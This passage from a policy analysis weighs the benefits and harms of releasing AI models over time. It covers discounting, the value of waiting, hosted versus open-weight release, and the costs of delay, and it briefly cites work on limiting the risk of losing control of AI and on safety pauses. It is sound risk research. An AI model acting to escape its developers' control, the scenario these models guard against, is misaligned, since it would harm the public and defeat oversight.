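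An analyst can multiply harm to outsiders by an extra weight. In the scenario where somebody else publishes an equivalent after six months, the benefits of the release would still exceed its weighted harms unless that weight were above about 4.5. People who think that no benefit to one group can justify certain harms to another would reject the whole method.

The developer's calculation can differ from society's in either direction. In Commey's model, the developer subtracts from its profit only the share of the harm that it bears itself. If that share is 10%, a release that does 250 of harm costs the developer 25, so the developer gains by publishing whenever the extra profit is more than 25. A developer that earns money from subscriptions may also keep its AI model closed when publishing it would do more good. Commey concludes that the developer's preference is a poor guide to what is best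 for society.

### How existing guidance treats time

Official and company guidance on AI generally recommends that developers update their risk estimates, but it seldom covers how long a benefit or harm will last. For example, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (second public draft, 2025) advises developers to estimate how likely each kind of misuse is and how much harm it would do, compared with the tools attackers already have. It also advises revising the estimates when society becomes more or less vulnerable, but its instructions for these assessments don't call for a time horizon or a rate of decline.

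Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a risk report every three to six months explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The requirements do not specify a discount rate or the number of years to consider. Frequent reviews make this less of a problem for a closed model, because the company can restrict it or switch it off if the risks come to outweigh the benefits. A developer of open-weight models cannot withdraw them after release, so it has to forecast their future benefits and harms beforehand.

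OpenAI's framework uses timing as a yes-or-no criterion. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Losses from a stream of thefts that halves every 14 years could slowly build up to a large total, even though the thefts might be neither immediate nor irreversible. These criteria may change, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

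Tse and colleagues' framework, written specifically for open weights, comes closer. They make the acceptable level of risk depend on how well society could withstand misuse at the time of release, so the same model might be too dangerous one year and acceptable a few years later. They also tell developers to repeat their tests after any material change, such as to a model's training data or its ability to use tools. But their chapter on evaluating risk gives no method for estimating how the harm from a published model will change over the following years.

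Medical regulators have asked about duration for longer. Under FDA's *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019), which applies to new devices, the agency considers how long a benefit should last and how long the adverse consequences of a harmful event last, according to the trade magazine 24x7. These durations seem to concern the individual patient, so they wouldn't necessarily show that a device's software will be out of date in three years. An AI developer could still estimate both durations for society as a whole.

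One likely reason for the gap is that even the starting values are hard to measure. In 2024 the US telecommunications agency NTIA called it "extremely difficult" to quantify the added risks and benefits of open models. Many developers also do little of the testing that could help. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family followed all four evaluation practices it proposes, and most followed none.

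Commey proposes that every release decision come with a written memo. It would include the time horizon, an estimate of how likely each group would be to get a similar model without the release, and a list of events that should reopen the decision, such as a new foreign model or a sharp fall in the cost of running one. Outsiders could then see the assumption about rival releases and check it later. The memo would be more useful if it also included estimates of d and k, even rough ones, because accounting for them in the first example turns a fivefold advantage into a loss.

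## When harm cannot be undone: the value of waiting and of staying able to withdraw

A present-value calculation compares releasing a model now with never releasing it, but developers have other options. They can wait until they know more about the harm, or release the model in a form they can withdraw. Economists worked out why such options are valuable in the 1970s, while studying wilderness that could not be restored once built on.

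Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that a positive expected gain is not enough to justify building a permanent project now if people will later learn more about its consequences, because building now gives up the chance to act on that information. Claude Henry published the same result the same year and called it the "irreversibility effect".

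### Three ways to release the same model

Suppose a model brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 35% chance that it also causes a harm of 40 in the second period. Just before that period begins, everyone learns whether it will cause the harm. Future amounts count as much as present ones.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 10 + 10 − 0.35 × 40 | 6 |
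| Wait, then publish only if the model is safe | 0.65 × 10 | 6.5 |
| Host the model now, and withdraw it before the harm if it is unsafe | 10 + 0.65 × 10 | 16.5 |

Waiting is slightly better than publishing now, even though publishing now has a positive expected value and would pass a simple comparison of benefits and harms. Waiting gives up a certain 10 in the first period, but avoiding a 35% chance of a net loss of 30 in the second is worth 10.5. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the general rule that a permanent investment should go ahead only if deferring it costs more than the information gained by waiting is worth.

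If no information were coming, waiting would be worth nothing, because publishing in the second period would lose 4 on average. The prospect of learning raises the value of waiting from 0 to 6.5, and economists call this increase the *quasi-option value*. The OECD explains in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that it arises only when a decision combines uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

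With a benefit b per period and a harm H that has probability p, waiting beats publishing when

$$p(H-b) > b$$

In the example, this means a probability above one third. Publishing now has a positive expected value whenever the probability is below one half. If the probability is between one third and one half, a developer that asks only whether the expected benefits exceed the expected harms will publish too soon.

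The advantage of waiting is small here and depends on the harm lasting. If better defences reduced the harm from 40 to 38 by the second period, publishing now would be worth 6.7, while waiting would still be worth 6.5. The advantage of hosting is much larger, because being able to withdraw the model adds 10.5 to the value of publishing and users don't have to wait for the benefit.

### Learning without a release

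The value of 6.5 for waiting is based on the assumption that the truth becomes known even if nobody uses the model. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning" and notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed it too. For AI, it would mean that laboratory tests or the passage of time reveal the harm.

In the example, waiting beats publishing only if the tests would catch a harmful model more than 95% of the time. The 2025 laboratory trial with biology novices was far too small to be that reliable.

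If the harm shows up only in real use and not in tests, waiting is worth nothing. Publishing is still worth 6, because nobody can act on the harm once it is known. Hosting is still worth 16.5.

Waiting can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to learning. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very reluctant to accept less now in return for more later.

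### Acemoglu and Lensman: gradual adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that have adopted it by then will be unable to switch back.

A sector should adopt the new technology when the extra output today exceeds the expected loss from a disaster:

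$$Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{r-g_O} + \frac{(\delta-1)\,Q_N}{r-g_N}\right]$$

Q<sub>N</sub> and Q<sub>O</sub> are yearly output with the new and the old technology, g<sub>N</sub> and g<sub>O</sub> are their growth rates, and r is the discount rate. The probability that a disaster is coming at all is μ, and λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming. The probability that the sector can't switch back is η, and δ is the yearly damage as a multiple of the sector's new output.

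Every year without a disaster lowers μ, the probability that one is coming. Acemoglu and Lensman start μ at 20% and assume that a disaster, if one is coming, arrives after 20 years on average. After 20 quiet years μ is about 8%, and after 40 it is about 3%. The least dangerous sectors should therefore adopt first and the most dangerous last. With damages of one to five times a sector's output and an even chance of being unable to switch back, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%.

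In this result, a better technology spreads more slowly because the damage grows along with the technology's abilities. At a discount rate of 4%, the present value of permanent damage is the yearly amount divided by 0.014 at the lower growth rate and by 0.002 at the higher one, a sevenfold difference. The result therefore depends on a growth rate very close to the discount rate. It also depends on damages larger than the technology's output. When damages are small, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth speeds up adoption.

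Under their condition, how fast to adopt depends heavily on reversibility. If every sector could switch back, η would be zero, and each should adopt the new technology as soon as it produces more than the old one. If no sector could switch back, full adoption at the lower growth rate would take about ten years longer than in their example. A hosted model is closer to the first case, and published weights are closer to the second.

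Firms that bear only part of the damage will adopt too early, and the most dangerous sectors may even adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use of the technology, ideally at a different rate in each sector, or banning it in the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough.

Their biggest assumption is that society learns at the same speed however few sectors use the technology. They defend it by arguing that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but leave learning through use to future work. *Dark Speculation* (2025) adds that the regulator must have some idea of the damage in advance and may greatly overestimate it. In the two-period example, if the real risk is 20% but the regulator believes it is 35%, waiting yields 8 when publishing would have yielded 12. Underestimating the risk can also lead to the worse choice. If the real risk is 50% but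 the regulator believes it is 20%, publishing yields nothing when waiting would have yielded 5.

### Gans: learning through use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that people discover harm only by using AI. In Gans's two-period model, the chance of noticing a real harm in the first period equals the share of potential users who have adopted. If half of them adopt and nothing goes wrong, a 35% estimated probability that the harm is real falls to about 21%. If all of them adopt, they learn for certain whether it is real.

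The table applies this model to a benefit of 10 and a possible harm of 40 in each period, without discounting. Unlike in the earlier example, the harm can occur in the first period. The table shows what share of potential users should have the AI in that period, assuming that laboratory tests, where available, always find the harm.

| Chance that the AI is harmful | Nobody learns anything | Tests reveal harm, withdrawal possible | Tests reveal harm, withdrawal impossible | Use reveals harm, withdrawal possible | Use reveals harm, withdrawal impossible |
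|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 67% |
| 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| 35% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the risk is below 25%. When use reveals the harm and withdrawal is possible, full adoption is best even at 35%. It loses 4 on average in the first period, but a 65% chance of a safe benefit of 10 in the second adds 6.5. Gans's condition for adopting is

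$$p < \frac{(1+v)\,b}{H+vb}$$

where v is the weight on the second period. With no discounting, the limit is 40%. (Gans's draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the derivation gives a plus.)

If withdrawal is impossible, the prospect of learning through use can slow adoption or speed it up. At a 20% risk, a planner who expected to learn nothing would release the AI to everyone, but one who expects to learn should withhold it from a third of users. At 27%, the planner who expected to learn nothing would release it to nobody, while the one who expects to learn should release it to almost half of users to learn from its use. At 35%, the potential harm is too great to justify even a release for the sake of learning.

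These economists therefore disagree mainly about where people can discover harm. Gans accepts that laboratory testing works for drugs and building materials, but argues that it works less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A generative model might make students lazier at first and better taught later, and no short test would show both effects.

Neither assumption fits all of the harms in the earlier cases. Testers could measure GLM-5.3's ability to attack Firefox without letting criminals use the model, but they could not measure how many criminals would use it that way. For an engineered epidemic, learning through use is unacceptable because the first clear sign of harm might be the epidemic itself. For a hospital model that could miss sick patients without anyone noticing, a small, closely supervised trial is often the best way to learn, and the hospital can stop the trial.

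### Replies from 2026

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both kinds of learning. Some harms appear only when a technology is widely used, some only after enough time, and some need both. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how widely a developer may deploy the technology at each date and changes as new information arrives.

The regulator bases the cap on how far it would go itself, given what it knows. The developer may know more, and it can go more slowly than the cap allows. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that developers care more about gains and less about losses than society does, so if a developer holds back, it must have a good reason, and its caution benefits everyone else too. They prove that no other policy gives a better worst-case result, whatever the developer has learned.

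The proof doesn't establish how high the cap should be. It also doesn't cover developers that are too cautious because others receive most of the benefit. A cap would not encourage those developers to release more.

Koh and Sanguanmoo note that going slowly also gives society time to reduce the harm. This can make waiting worthwhile even if nobody learns anything. In the two-period example, if new defences cut the possible harm from 40 to 5, publishing in the second period would be worth 8.25, more than publishing now with the harm still at 40.

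Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose rules in two stages. The regulator either allows full release or requires a test with a limited number of users, then uses the results to approve the AI or order its withdrawal. They cite Project Glasswing as a real example of such a test. In their model, the chance that a test reveals useful information is

$$\left(\frac{n}{\kappa}\right)^{\alpha}$$

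where n is the number of testers, κ is the number needed for certainty, and α is below 1. The first testers therefore teach the most. If α is 0.5, a test with a quarter of the users needed for certainty has a 50% chance of working.

Guerreiro and colleagues prefer limiting the number of users to imposing a tax because developers disagree about the risks. A tax that makes a worried developer test enough may have little effect on an optimistic one, and the regulator can't tell them apart.

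Their rule for permanent releases is less convincing. They would allow such a release whenever its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm. Arrow and Fisher showed that this rule is inadequate because it ignores the option to wait. A developer can also test a model with a small group before publishing its weights, as long as the group can use it only through the developer's servers.

### Staged release and hosted models

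These models imply that reversible steps should come first. A developer can test an AI model internally, share it with selected partners, offer it to the public as a hosted service, and only then publish the weights. It can stop at any step before the last. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) recommends a similar approach to companies deciding whether to adopt AI. A pilot costs a limited amount, gives the company information that waiting would not, and leaves it free to abandon the project.

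Hosting a model first can be worthwhile even if it serves fewer people than open weights would. Suppose hosting provides only 6 of the 10 units of value in the first period, because some users can't send their data to another company. If the developer hosts the model and then publishes the weights only if it proves safe, the expected value is 6 + 6.5 = 12.5, still twice the value of publishing now. If hosting provides only 3 units, the hosting period has to reveal a harmful model at least two-thirds of the time for this approach to match publishing now.

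A hosted service can also give a developer a misleading picture of what would happen if it published the weights. The developer can see what its customers ask for, but not what they would do with a copy whose safeguards they had removed. OpenAI tried to learn this in the laboratory with hostile versions of gpt-oss, and developers who plan to publish weights need such tests as well as a hosted stage.

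The stages also have to last long enough. A stage as short as the two weeks Z.ai gave its partners can reveal what a model can do, but it will rarely show how much harm people eventually do with it.

The value of 16.5 for hosting is a best case because it assumes that the developer will withdraw a harmful model. By then, the model may have millions of paying customers. If there is only an even chance that the developer withdraws it, the value falls to 11.25. Even a prompt withdrawal may not prevent all of the harm, since customers keep the attack code or images they have already made, and thieves may have copied the weights. If a fifth of the harm still occurs, hosting is worth 13.7. Both of these lower values are still well above the 6 for publishing now.

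The power to withdraw a model also has drawbacks for users. A government order, for example, cut Anthropic's customers off from two of its models. A hospital that depends on a hosted model needs a replacement ready, which gives it more to maintain. In a 2024 commentary, Gans suggests changing institutions and infrastructure to make AI adoption more reversible. A simple way for a hospital to do this is to keep its old system running for a while.

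### What delay costs

Delay harms people too. In the two-period example, the model is safe 65% of the time, and in those cases waiting deprives people of its benefits in the first period without preventing any harm. If a safe hospital model would save ten patients a month, delaying it for six months of extra testing means 60 more deaths. Those deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can say which patients the model would have saved, whereas an investigation can often identify the victims of a faulty model.

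Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this argument furthest. He compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. His summary, quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 445*, is "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He argues that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting, because everyone now alive will eventually die without better medicine.

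Even so, Bostrom finds that under many of the assumptions he tests, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, when there is something concrete to test. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper's case for acceleration "abhorrent" under present circumstances. Bostrom's argument is strongest for people who are ill now and weaker as a guide for society as a whole, because he deliberately counts only people who already exist, and a catastrophe would also prevent all future lives.

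Delay is also wasted if nothing useful happens during it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a leading developer that must limit the monthly risk of losing control of its AI but can't fall more than a year behind schedule, in case a rival overtakes it. In one plan, the developer puts all its computing power into safety research before resuming development, which cuts the total risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, while customers lose 13% of the value that AI services would have given them over five years. If safety research is more productive than that plan requires, a pause of seven and a half months can be enough, and customers lose only about 4%. If it is less than about 57% as productive as Gan's main estimate, no plan can meet both the risk limit and the deadline. The figures are based on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than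 measurements, and nobody knows how productive safety research is.

A rival can remove the benefit of waiting. In the two-period example, suppose another developer will publish an equivalent model in the second period regardless of the test results. The expected harm of 14 then occurs whether or not the first developer waits, and waiting only deprives users of the first period's benefit of 10.
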